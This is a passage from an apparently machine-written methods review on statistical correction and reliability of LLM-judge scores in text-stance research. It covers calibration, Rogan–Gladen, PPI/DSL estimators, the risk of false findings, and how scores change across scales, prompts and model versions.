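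*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) used isotonic regression to bring models' probabilities closer to the distribution of people's emotion labels for each text. This helped three models, though even for them more than a third of the texts didn't improve, and it made a fourth model slightly worse.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, found that calibration can help on one task and hurt on another. For each item, their system selects the judges it predicts will be reliable from a pool of ten and averages their scores. They fitted an isotonic map for each judge on each dataset and then rebuilt the system. On the task of judging whether answers stick to their sources, agreement with people, measured by Kendall's tau (a rank correlation based on pairs), rose from 0.67 to 0.69. On the task of judging whether summaries are complete, it fell from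 0.49 to 0.46. These changes are about as large as the variation between repeated runs in the main experiments, so the results for individual judges are more informative. On one set of summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people fell from 0.62 to 0.54 after the map turned many of its 5s into 4s. For some judges, the map gave every item the same score, so the items could no longer be ranked.

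### Using a map on another topic

A map describes how one judge's scores relate to people's ratings in one collection of texts. Morandi states that it can be used on new scores only if the labelled items come from the same population as the new ones and neither the judge nor the raters have changed in the meantime. A company can update the model used as the judge without the researcher noticing.

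A map fitted on one topic can easily fail on another. In the ten-text example, the judge scores neutral texts about railways at 0.67, and the fitted line corrects for this. Suppose the same judge scores texts about school uniforms accurately, with neutral ones at 0.50. The line fitted to the railway texts would introduce an error by lowering those neutral scores to 0.40, which would make the texts look mildly opposed.

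*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines this problem for judges' probabilities of being correct, in 448 transfers of a fitted map from one subject area to another. It argues that calibration depends on the distribution of cases as well as on the judge. A standard remedy, giving more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new cases, worked when the researchers constructed the difference between the areas themselves. It failed when the areas differed naturally, because the numerical representation of the texts didn't capture what had changed.

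It is safest to fit a separate map for each target proposition, just as Subasic and colleagues recommend a separate map for each grading criterion. At 100 labels each, a study of 30 propositions would need 3,000 human ratings, which removes much of the advantage of using an LLM judge. Morandi describes a compromise in which a statistical model fits a straight line for each topic but pulls the lines towards their average, most strongly for topics with few labels. The map for a new topic with only five labels could then also draw on labels from the other topics. His experiment covers only one grading scale, so it doesn't test whether this works.

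A few human labels per topic may help more when used in the judge itself than when used to map its scores onto human ratings. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) studies short programs that a language model writes to grade search results. Giving the model 16 human labels for a topic raised agreement with people by 0.10 to 0.17 on Krippendorff's alpha, and more than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. The labels also removed most of the programs' bias towards high grades, probably because they showed where people draw the line between grades. A stance prompt could likewise include one rated text for each point on the scale, though the researcher would still need other labelled texts to test whether this helped.

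## The case for correcting the final estimate, or relying on human labels alone

Many studies report only figures computed from many texts, such as the share of comments that support a proposal, the average position of a party's speeches, or a regression coefficient that links stance to the writer's age. A researcher can correct such a figure without correcting every score behind it, because a modest human-labelled set is enough to estimate how far the judge's errors have shifted the figure. Some go further and argue that once people have labelled a random sample, the safest estimate uses that sample alone, without the judge.

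The social-science studies in this debate use labels on political and social texts, and a few of those labels are for stance. Most of the work on the formulas concerns whether an answer is correct or which of two answers people prefer.

### Correcting a share

A judge that sorts comments into supportive and not supportive can make two kinds of error. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the proportion of supportive comments that it labels supportive, taking people's labels as the truth. Its specificity, q₀, is the proportion of the other comments that it correctly labels not supportive. If the true share of supportive comments is θ, the share that the judge reports is

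p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

The first term covers the supportive comments that the judge catches, and the second covers the other comments that it wrongly adds. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from a 1978 paper on using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges.

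Suppose a judge labels 40% of comments supportive, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The corrected share is 0.30 / 0.70, or 42.9%. If 429 of 1,000 comments are supportive, the judge correctly labels 343 of them supportive and mislabels 57 of the other 571 as supportive, which gives 400, the original 40%.

The judge undercounts support when more than a third of the comments are supportive, as in this example, and overcounts it when less than a third are. At exactly a third, its two kinds of error cancel out. Because the error varies with the true share, no fixed adjustment would correct the judge's results in every case. The judge also understates changes in support. Its share moves by only q₀ + q₁ − 1 = 0.7 points for each point of real change, so a real rise of 10 points would show up as a rise of 7.

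That quantity, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. The formula divides by it, so the estimate is very unstable when the judge is weak. Suppose the judge labels 40% of comments supportive and has a sensitivity of 0.55. If its specificity is 0.60, the corrected share is 0 / 0.15, or zero. If its specificity is 0.65, the corrected share is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. An estimate of specificity from 100 non-supportive comments has a standard error of about 0.05, which is too large to distinguish these two cases.

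The confidence interval therefore has to include the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues gave a formula for this interval and tested it on simulated data, with 1,000 judged items and 200 human labels. The usual 95% interval around the raw share almost never contained the true share, except at the few values of the true share where the judge's errors cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. For more than two labels, such as favour, against and neutral, the same approach uses a table of how often the judge mistakes each label for each of the others.

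### Correcting a mean

A score on a continuous scale has no sensitivity or specificity, so its mean needs a different correction. Suppose the judge's scores for 10,000 speeches, on a scale from 0 to 1, average 0.62. People rate a random 200 of the speeches, and their ratings average 0.08 lower than the judge's scores for the same 200. The corrected mean is

0.62 − 0.08 = 0.54

In general,

corrected mean = judge's mean over all texts + mean of (human rating − judge score) over the labelled texts

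This method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that its estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is. The judge's quality affects only the precision. If the differences between ratings and scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the corrected mean has a standard error of about 0.011. The 200 human ratings alone, with a standard deviation of 0.25, would give 0.018. But if the differences had a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error would rise to 0.021, and the researcher would do better to use the human ratings alone.

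A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

corrected mean = human mean + λ × (judge's mean over all texts − judge's mean over the labelled texts)

Suppose people's ratings of the 200 speeches average 0.56 and the judge's scores for them average 0.64. The judge's mean for the whole collection is 0.62, which suggests that the sample is slightly more supportive than the rest. With λ = 1, the formula subtracts the full difference of 0.02 from the human mean and gives 0.54, as before. With λ = 0 it gives the human mean of 0.56, and with λ = 0.8 it gives 0.544.

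When the labelled set is a small part of the collection, the weight that gives the most precise estimate is close to the covariance of ratings and scores divided by the variance of the scores. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) keeps the weight between 0 and 1. If a judge's scores are unrelated to people's ratings, the weight is near 0 and the estimate is close to the mean of the human ratings.

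The maps for single scores can also help correct the final estimate. Chen and colleagues fit a curve to predict the human rating, use that prediction in place of the weighted score, and then correct the remaining average error. In a simulation where the judge used only three values and the corresponding ratings were unevenly spaced, the curve gave narrower intervals than PPI++. A badly fitting map makes the mean less precise but doesn't bias it. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping the judge's probabilities instead of only its most likely label can affect precision in a similar way in corrected regressions.

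### What a judge adds to 200 human labels

We can compare the methods on the earlier examples using Chen and colleagues' formulas. Suppose people label a random 200 of 10,000 comments, and each judge classifies 40% of the comments as supportive. The table shows the standard error of the estimated supportive share, in percentage points.

| Method | Good judge (sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.90, true share 42.9%) | Weak judge (sensitivity 0.55, specificity 0.65, true share 25%) |
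|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.6 | 17.2 |
| PPI | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| PPI++ | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The raw share has a standard error of only 0.5 points, but it is 2.9 points too low for the good judge and 15 points too high for the weak one.

Even with the good judge, Rogan–Gladen is no more precise than human labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive a condition that must hold for the method to be more precise than the same number of human labels. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, and even then the method can be more precise only for shares near a half. None of the seven judges they tested on comparisons of chatbot answers met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On an easier benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini met it.

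PPI++ does better, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* expresses its gain as a number of human labels:

effective labels = m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

Here m is the number of human labels, N is the number of texts and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. The 200 labels are worth about 392 with the good judge, whose ρ² is 0.50, and 206 with the weak judge, whose ρ² is 0.03. The paper's simulations suggest aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes the labels worth roughly one and a half times their number. The paper advises dropping the judge if ρ² is below 0.2.

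### Which texts people should label

PPI depends on the labelled texts being a random sample. Suppose the judge is right on average about plain speeches but scores sarcastic ones 0.40 too high, and a fifth of the speeches are sarcastic. The average error is then 0.08, and the corrected mean is 0.54. If a researcher instead chooses difficult speeches to label, and half of those are sarcastic, they will measure an average error of 0.20 and report a mean of 0.42.

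Researchers can label difficult texts more often, provided they know each text's chance of selection and weight the labels accordingly. Every text needs some chance of selection, because the labeled sample can't represent texts that could never be chosen.

The correction also needs labels that were not used to develop the judge. If a researcher rewrites the prompt after looking at the judge's errors on the labelled texts, the judge will do better on those texts than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* compares even informal changes of this kind to p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. A researcher who keeps labelling until the result looks convincing also loses the usual statistical guarantees. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with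 Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that stay valid under such stopping.

### Regressions and design-based supervised learning

In social science, much of this work goes back to *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023). It studies regressions where the outcome comes from a text, such as whether a post contains hate speech, and the explanatory variables describe the text's author. If young people use more sarcasm and the judge misreads sarcasm, the judge's errors will look like an effect of age. In one of the paper's simulations, the labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals for the regression coefficients contained the true values only 40% of the time.

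Their method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), gives every text a corrected outcome:

corrected outcome = g + (R/π)(Y − g)

Here g is the human label predicted from the judge's label and other information about the text. Y is the human label, R is 1 if people labelled the text and 0 if they didn't, and π is the text's chance of being selected for labelling. The researcher then runs the regression on the corrected outcomes.

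Suppose people label 100 of 10,000 texts at random, so π is 0.01. For a supportive text with a prediction of 0.7, the corrected outcome is 0.7 if nobody labels it and 0.7 + 0.3/0.01 = 30.7 if somebody labels it. Neither value makes sense as a stance score, but their average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 30.7 = 1, which is the correct label. The average is correct for any prediction, so the method works with any pattern of errors by the judge. To keep each prediction independent of the label it is compared with, Egami and colleagues split the texts into five groups and predict each group using labels from the other four.

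DSL was tested on 18 datasets. In the first test, a regression related the topic of bills in the US Congress to the sponsor's chamber, party and ideology. DSL's error was 14% lower than with human labels alone when GPT-3 labelled the bills without examples, and 31% lower when GPT-3 was given five examples. The tests on the other datasets estimated how common a category was, using 100 human labels. For misinformation, the share calculated from the model's labels alone was 9 points off, and its confidence intervals contained the true share 0.6% of the time. DSL removed the bias, and its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for human labels alone. For toxicity, where the model's labels were correct only 57% of the time, the typical error was 4.9 points with DSL and 5.0 with human labels alone.

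The method needs the whole collection before labelling starts, and it doesn't give usable scores for individual texts. It also covers only regressions where the text supplies the outcome. When the judge's score is an explanatory variable instead, for example in a study of whether a party's position affects its vote, even random errors bias the coefficient, usually towards zero. Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, address this by building several measures from separate parts of the data and using one to correct for the noise in another. This requires no new data but relies on the errors in the measures being unrelated, which is doubtful if the same judge misreads the same phrases in each part.

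### Comparing the estimators

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues compared DSL and PPI on four text datasets, using labels from four models including DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, 2025). For each dataset they ran a regression with four explanatory variables and measured how close each method came to the result from labelling everything by hand. On average, PPI came closer than human labels alone at every size of hand-labelled set, and DSL came closer than both at nearly every size.

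DSL was less dependable, though. On one dataset, about misinformation, it did worse than human labels alone throughout. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues could not find the cause, but suggest that dividing by small selection probabilities may make DSL unstable. They started at 200 human labels because both corrections became unstable below that. This is twice the 100 that Egami and colleagues used, but estimating four coefficients takes more information than estimating one share.

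For shares, Chen and colleagues proved that PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples for any imperfect judge that does better than guessing, and that PPI++ with the best weight is more precise still. They then tested the methods on people's choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other chatbots, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. In each of 1,000 random splits, they used about 10% of the human choices (41 to 49) as the labelled set. In some comparisons, the intervals around the raw share never contained the true value. PPI++ had close to the intended 90% coverage with intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide, while Rogan–Gladen's intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, covering most of the range from 0 to 1.

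An ordinary interval computed from 41 to 49 human labels alone would be only about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the correction removed the bias, but these judges did not improve precision. Their J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, so ρ² was about 0.2 or less, too low to justify using them under the rule of thumb. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that simulate survey respondents, where human labels removed bias more reliably than the models' answers improved precision.

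### Reusing a labelled set for another source

Labels would cost much less if a researcher could use the same set for several collections. Lee and colleagues argue that Rogan–Gladen is useful here because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how common support is. Suppose the good judge from the earlier example has a labelled set in which 70% of the comments are supportive. It would label 59% of them supportive, so PPI would add 11 points to its results. If the judge then reports 40% for a new collection, PPI's correction gives 51%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 42.9%.

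But this works only if the judge makes each kind of error at the same rate in both collections. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that assumption on exam answers from two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but Rogan–Gladen, using one labelled set for both models, estimated that it was 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. PPI++, using separate labels for each model, got the direction right and estimated that Gemma was 15 points ahead, but its interval also excluded the true value.

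Checking whether J differs between the sources doesn't fully protect against this. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. Rogan–Gladen with shared labels still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. PPI++ would not help. Fiedler shows that it becomes Rogan–Gladen when its labels come from another source. It then multiplies the judge's results by 1/J, which also multiplies any difference in the error rates.

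Labelled speeches from only one party are a poor basis for comparing that party with another. If one party states its views plainly and the other uses irony, the judge's sensitivity will probably differ between them. A researcher who wants to compare parties should label a random sample from each.

### The sceptics' evidence

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) provide the most extensive evidence against trusting a judge's labels. They use "LLM hacking" to mean wrong conclusions that result from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether intentional or not. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including two on stance, with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

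They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether two groups of texts differ in how often a label applies, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression with the human labels and one with each set of model labels. They counted an error when a regression with model labels led to a different conclusion from the one with human labels at the usual 5% significance level. The table shows the average error rates for some of the models.

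| Labels from | False positives | Missed effects | Wrong direction | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is the average of two numbers, the first column and the sum of the next two. Larger models missed far fewer effects than the smallest model but produced about as many false positives. The overall risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on tasks about ideology, factuality and the framing of issues. Even on a task where the labels had an F-score of 96 out of 100, the risk was 16%.

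The results are worse for deliberate misuse. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. Where there was a real difference, some combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and some combination reversed it in 68.3%. Using only the seven best models reduced the false positive figure from 94.4% to 69.7%.

The 94.4% measures the opportunity to find a false difference, and part of it comes from the number of attempts, since 18 models and at least five prompts gave 90 or more. Ninety independent tests, each with the correct 5% error rate, would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. An honest researcher who uses one model and one prompt faces the 26% false positive rate in the table, which is still five times the intended rate.

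Baumann and colleagues may have underestimated the problem, because they removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, and those are likely to be hard for a judge too. However, the best-performing model they tested was GPT-4o, and current judges are much more capable. That should reduce missed effects, but the false positives in the table hardly fell as models improved.

### Why 100 human labels can beat 100,000 model labels

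Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce these errors. With 100 human labels and no judge, the false-positive rate was about 10%. With model labels, or an uncorrected mixture of model and human labels, it was 30% to 38%. They conclude that 100 human labels control false positives better than 100,000 model labels.

Adding more model labels can make a difference in the judge's error rates look more convincingly like a real difference between groups. Suppose half the comments in each of two groups are supportive, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 in both but a specificity of 0.90 in the first and 0.85 in the second. It will label 45% of the first group and 47.5% of the second as supportive. With 1,000 comments in total, this false difference is statistically significant about 12% of the time. With 10,000 it is significant about 71% of the time, and with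 100,000 practically always.

However, a method that rarely finds anything will also have a low false-positive rate. The random labels in the table had a false-positive rate of only 8%, but they missed 93% of the real effects. A small set of human labels has some of the same weakness. The next table continues the example with 5,000 comments in each group. It assumes a ρ² of 0.5 for PPI++, and the last column shows the case where true support is 45% in one group and 55% in the other.

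| Method | False positives when there is no difference | Real 10-point difference missed |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | 71% | about 1% or less |
| 100 human labels | 5% | 83% |
| PPI++ with 100 human labels | 5% | 71% |
| 1,000 human labels | 5% | 11% |

### The reply from those who defend correction

The comparison between 100 human labels and 100,000 model labels leaves out correction, but the study also found that correction controls false positives. It tested confidence-driven inference, in which people label more of the texts that the judge is likely to have got wrong, and the estimate is then adjusted for those texts' higher chance of selection. With 100 human labels, this method brought the false positive rate to the intended 5%. DSL also reduced false positives substantially.

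Correcting the estimate increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with using an uncorrected mixture of labels. Baumann and colleagues describe this as an inherent statistical trade-off. Defenders of correction can add that the uncorrected mixture is the wrong standard, since it finds so many effects partly by treating the judge's errors as information. The fair comparison is with using the same number of human labels and no judge. In the example above, PPI++ misses fewer effects than using those human labels alone, without producing more false positives.

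*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* supports correcting the final estimate with evidence from simulations. Its nine corrected tests kept the false positive rate near 5% across 2,046 scenarios per test in which there was no real difference. In comparisons of three groups, the chance of detecting a real effect was about 9 percentage points higher on average with correction than with human labels alone.

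Baumann and colleagues found the opposite on real texts. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best balance between false positives and missed effects at every significance level they tried. It also had the lowest average risk of all the methods, about 20%. Adding labels from a strong model reduced the risk only when there were very few human labels.

The two results may differ because researchers specify the error patterns in simulations, while in real data some labels can be much rarer than others. Baumann and colleagues split tasks with many categories into yes-or-no questions, so some of their labels were probably rare. If 2% of texts have a label, a random sample of 100 contains about two of them, which is too few to estimate how the judge errs. Older models also have a lower ρ² and so add less precision. The simulations are probably the better guide for a stance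 study where support and opposition are both common and a current judge agrees well with people. For a rare stance, it is safer to follow the sceptics' advice and spend the whole budget on human labels.

Correction also doesn't stop a researcher from trying many prompts and reporting the most favourable result. Even if each corrected estimate is valid by itself, the most favourable of 90 is not. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model, prompt and settings before the analysis and reporting every combination tried.

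Both camps treat the human labels as correct, which is a strong assumption for stance. If people's error rates are known, for example from expert-reviewed texts, researchers can correct for them too. If they are unknown, one label per text is generally not enough to determine the true rate, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains for audits of AI answers. Having several people label each text gives some idea of how often they err, but the same budget then covers fewer texts.

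## Does the score survive a change of scale, wording or run?

Researchers who use a judge's raw scores assume that the judge would give the same text the same score tomorrow, and an equivalent score on another scale. Researchers who map those scores onto human ratings assume this too. Correcting only the final estimate is safer, provided the judge scores the human-labelled texts in the same way as the rest. Recent experiments have tested whether scores are this stable, mostly on tasks other than stance.

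### Sixteen scales for the same texts

In October 2026, Jo and colleagues had five models score the same texts on 16 scales. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, were signed (such as −5 to +5) or unsigned (such as 0 to 10), and allowed decimals or only whole numbers. The models scored 1,700 news sentences for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity. Each model used both a plain prompt and one with a rubric, a set of detailed criteria to score before giving the overall number.

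The researchers compared pairs of scales that differed in only one respect, after converting all scores to a range from 0 to 1. They measured scale sensitivity in two ways. Numerical sensitivity is the average distance that a text's score moves between scales s and t:

numerical sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ |z_s − z_t|

Here z_s and z_t are the text's converted scores and N is the number of texts. Semantic sensitivity is the share of texts that change category when the range is cut into equal thirds:

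semantic sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ 1[g(z_s) ≠ g(z_t)]

The function g gives the category (low, middle or high), and the bracket equals 1 if the two categories differ and 0 if they match. A move from 0.30 to 0.36 changes the category, while a much larger move from 0.70 to 0.95 does not.

| What changed | Average move | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Decimals or whole numbers | 0.098 | 19.2% |
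| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Signed or unsigned | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Changing one design choice moves scores by about a tenth of the scale and puts about one text in five into a different category. The share that changes category depends heavily on the task. It was 29% to 40% of the comments for toxicity, 13% to 15% of the news sentences for political leaning, and 8% to 10% of the reviews for sentiment. Of the three tasks, political leaning is the best guide to stance, because it concerns politics and has two opposite poles.

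Rounding explains some of this movement. If scores are spread evenly, rounding them to a 3-point scale moves them by 0.125 on average, and Jo and colleagues measured 0.146 when they switched 3-point scales between decimals and whole numbers. But on a 21-point scale, rounding would account for only about 0.013, and the scores still moved by 0.078. Ordinary variation between runs explains another part, but the comparison never used the same scale twice, so it doesn't show how much.

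Rubrics changed either measure by less than 0.01, which suggests that the instability comes from turning a judgement into a number, not from vague criteria. More reasoning helped slightly, as the average move shrank by 0.006 to 0.016 when the three downloadable models reasoned at their highest setting instead of their lowest. But for one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, the higher setting also raised the share of texts that switched category when the number of points changed, from 19.1% to 22.0%.

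### What zero means on a signed scale

Using a signed scale affected toxicity scores the most. On signed scales with decimals, the models put 47% to 52% of comments in the top third, compared with 12% to 22% on unsigned ones. Jo and colleagues think the models took 0 to mean "not toxic", although the prompt gave that meaning to the lowest number. A mildly toxic comment might then get 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, that score becomes 0.7, which counts as highly toxic, while a 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 becomes 0.4.

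The survey experiment described earlier found that human raters also take negative numbers to mean the opposite of a quality. Jo and colleagues cite a second experiment, by Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad, in which numbering a 7-point scale from −3 to +3 instead of 1 to 7 shifted answers towards the positive end.

On a signed stance scale, zero naturally means neutral. An unsigned scale is riskier because a judge may read 0 as no support instead of opposition. In the political-leaning prompts, which named both poles and the midpoint, whether the scale was signed mattered no more than the other design choices.

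### Longer scales and shifted scales

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested which scale brings model judges closest to people. Twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. The items came from six benchmarks covering topics such as answer quality, sentence similarity and toxicity. The researchers measured agreement between the average model score and the average human rating, using an intraclass correlation that also penalises differences in level. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

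This is weak support for always using 0 to 5. The lead over 0–100 is small for a test of only 150 items, and the best scale varied by benchmark, with 0–100 ahead on sentence similarity and 0–10 on chatbot answers. Li and colleagues also checked how well each model's scores agreed across the scales, using all 5,497 items in the benchmarks. Agreement averaged about 0.95 for toxicity but only 0.74 for chatbot answers, where it fell to 0.48 for the weakest model. Toxicity may look more stable here than in Jo and colleagues' study because all three scales started at 0 and had no negative values.

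Renumbering a scale can change the results, an effect Fujinuma (2025) calls score-range bias. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, small models rated the coherence of 1,600 news summaries on a five-point scale numbered 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 or 3–7. The rank correlation between Llama 3.1 8B's scores and human ratings ranged from 0.26 to 0.43 depending on the numbering, although adding 1 to every number should not change the order of the summaries. On the 2–6 scale, the model gave most summaries a 4. Score-range bias is one way heaping damages the order of scores as well as their level.

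### Two proposed remedies

Fujinuma's remedy, contrastive decoding, uses a second, smaller model from the same family. The smaller model tends to favour the same numbers as the judge but is much worse at judging summaries. Subtracting its preferences should therefore remove the bias and leave most of the judgement. For each possible score k, the program computes

ln p_judge(k) − λ · ln p_small(k)

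and picks the score with the highest result. The constant λ sets how much the smaller model counts, and Fujinuma tuned it on a tenth of the articles. If the judge puts 0.6 on "4" and 0.4 on "5", it would normally write 4. If the smaller model puts 0.8 on "4" and 0.2 on "5", then with λ = 0.5 the results are −0.40 and −0.11, so the program picks 5.

The table shows the rank correlation with people, with and without this correction:

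| Numbering | Llama 8B | Llama 8B, corrected | Qwen 14B | Qwen 14B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 1–5 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2–6 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 3–7 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

The correction helps most where the judge did worst, and it narrows the differences between numberings. It can make the scores worse if the second model is too capable, because the program then subtracts sound judgement along with the bias. When a 7B model replaced the 3B one, the corrected Qwen 14B's correlation on the 1–5 scale fell from 0.47 to 0.28.

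Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure the bias more directly. They ask the judge for a random whole number within the scale and record the probability it gives each one. An unbiased model would give them all the same probability, U. The correction for each number y is

B(y) = ln U − ln P_random(y)

and the program adds λ · B(y) to the judge's own value for y before turning the values into probabilities. On a 0–4 scale, U is 0.2. If the judge gives 3 a probability of 0.5 and 4 a probability of 0.1 when asked for a random number, it favours 3. Suppose it then scores a text with 0.6 on "3" and 0.4 on "4". With λ = 0.5 these become 0.40 and 0.60, and the probability-weighted score rises from 3.4 to 3.6.

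The correction worked better when the prompt for random numbers also described the scoring task. Across five small models, this version raised the average rank correlation from 0.34 to 0.38 for summaries and from 0.62 to 0.72 for sentence similarity. Most of the gain on sentence similarity came from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The correction barely helped when the models scored the helpfulness of chatbot answers. Most of them gave too many answers a 3 but did not strongly favor 3 when asked for random numbers, so the correction made 3 even more likely. Asato and colleagues also found that the bias varied with the model, the task and the scale, so it needs to be measured separately for each combination.

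Both methods need token probabilities, and both papers tune λ on human labels. Neither paper measures whether a text gets an equivalent score on two scales after the correction, which stance researchers would need to know.

### Repeated runs

Running the same prompt again usually leaves averages almost unchanged but alters many individual scores. *Review Arcade* (2026), which tests models as reviewers of research papers, found that measures of overall accuracy varied by about 0.02 between runs, but for 40.5% of the papers the three runs did not all give the same score. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), which covers judgements of chatbot answers, a rerun moved the overall result by about a point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes.

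Most differences between runs are small. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models graded short exam answers from 0 to 4. Two runs gave the same score 36% to 72% of the time, but the average difference was only 0.10 to 0.24 points, and the intraclass correlation for a single run was at least 0.935. Setting the temperature to 0 removes much of the variation. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports at least 95.5% agreement over five runs at that setting.

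In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot configurations rate the long-term effects of 40 US presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. These ratings measure the chatbots' own judgements rather than the stance of a text. Consecutive runs differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, or about 3% to 6% of the scale. They gave opposite signs in less than 1% of cases for the Claude models and almost 4% for Gemini.

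### Reworded prompts

Rewording generally changes scores more than rerunning does. In *Review Arcade*, different prompts moved the average error by up to about 0.25, more than ten times the variation between runs. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, replacing words with synonyms shifted the results by about 3 percentage points, a shift that could be due to chance, but rearranging the clauses of the prompt shifted them by 8 to 28 points. Labels were more stable in *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which used three paraphrases of a prompt that rates how exposed job tasks are to automation. Between 84% and 89% of the tasks kept their yes-or-no label, and nearly all stayed within one step on the finer scale.

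The order of the items in a prompt also affects the scores. Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions each day but used the same order for both runs on that day. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day, and he considers the new order the most likely cause. A researcher who puts many texts into one prompt should therefore shuffle them and score them more than once.

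Some of this sensitivity reflects ambiguity in the texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tried 64 versions of a prompt on social-science texts and found that the labels often changed most on texts that people also find ambiguous, though this varied by model. A researcher can therefore find out which texts are hard to place by trying several wordings, but not by repeating one.

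### New model versions

Switching to a newer version of the judge model can shift the overall level of scores far more than rerunning the same version does. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and rate them from 1 to 4, where 3 and 4 mean acceptance. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share accepted fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, released seven months later. On a smaller sample, rerunning either version changed the decision on only one paper.

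Changing the prompt did not fix this. When Guo told both versions that about 30% of papers are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Part of the difference was already in the written reviews. Guo removed the scores from each version's reviews and had both versions rate the remaining text. The newer version's reviews led to an acceptance rate 35 points lower, and they listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older version. A newer model scoring stance might likewise notice more hedges in a speech, as well as use the scale differently.

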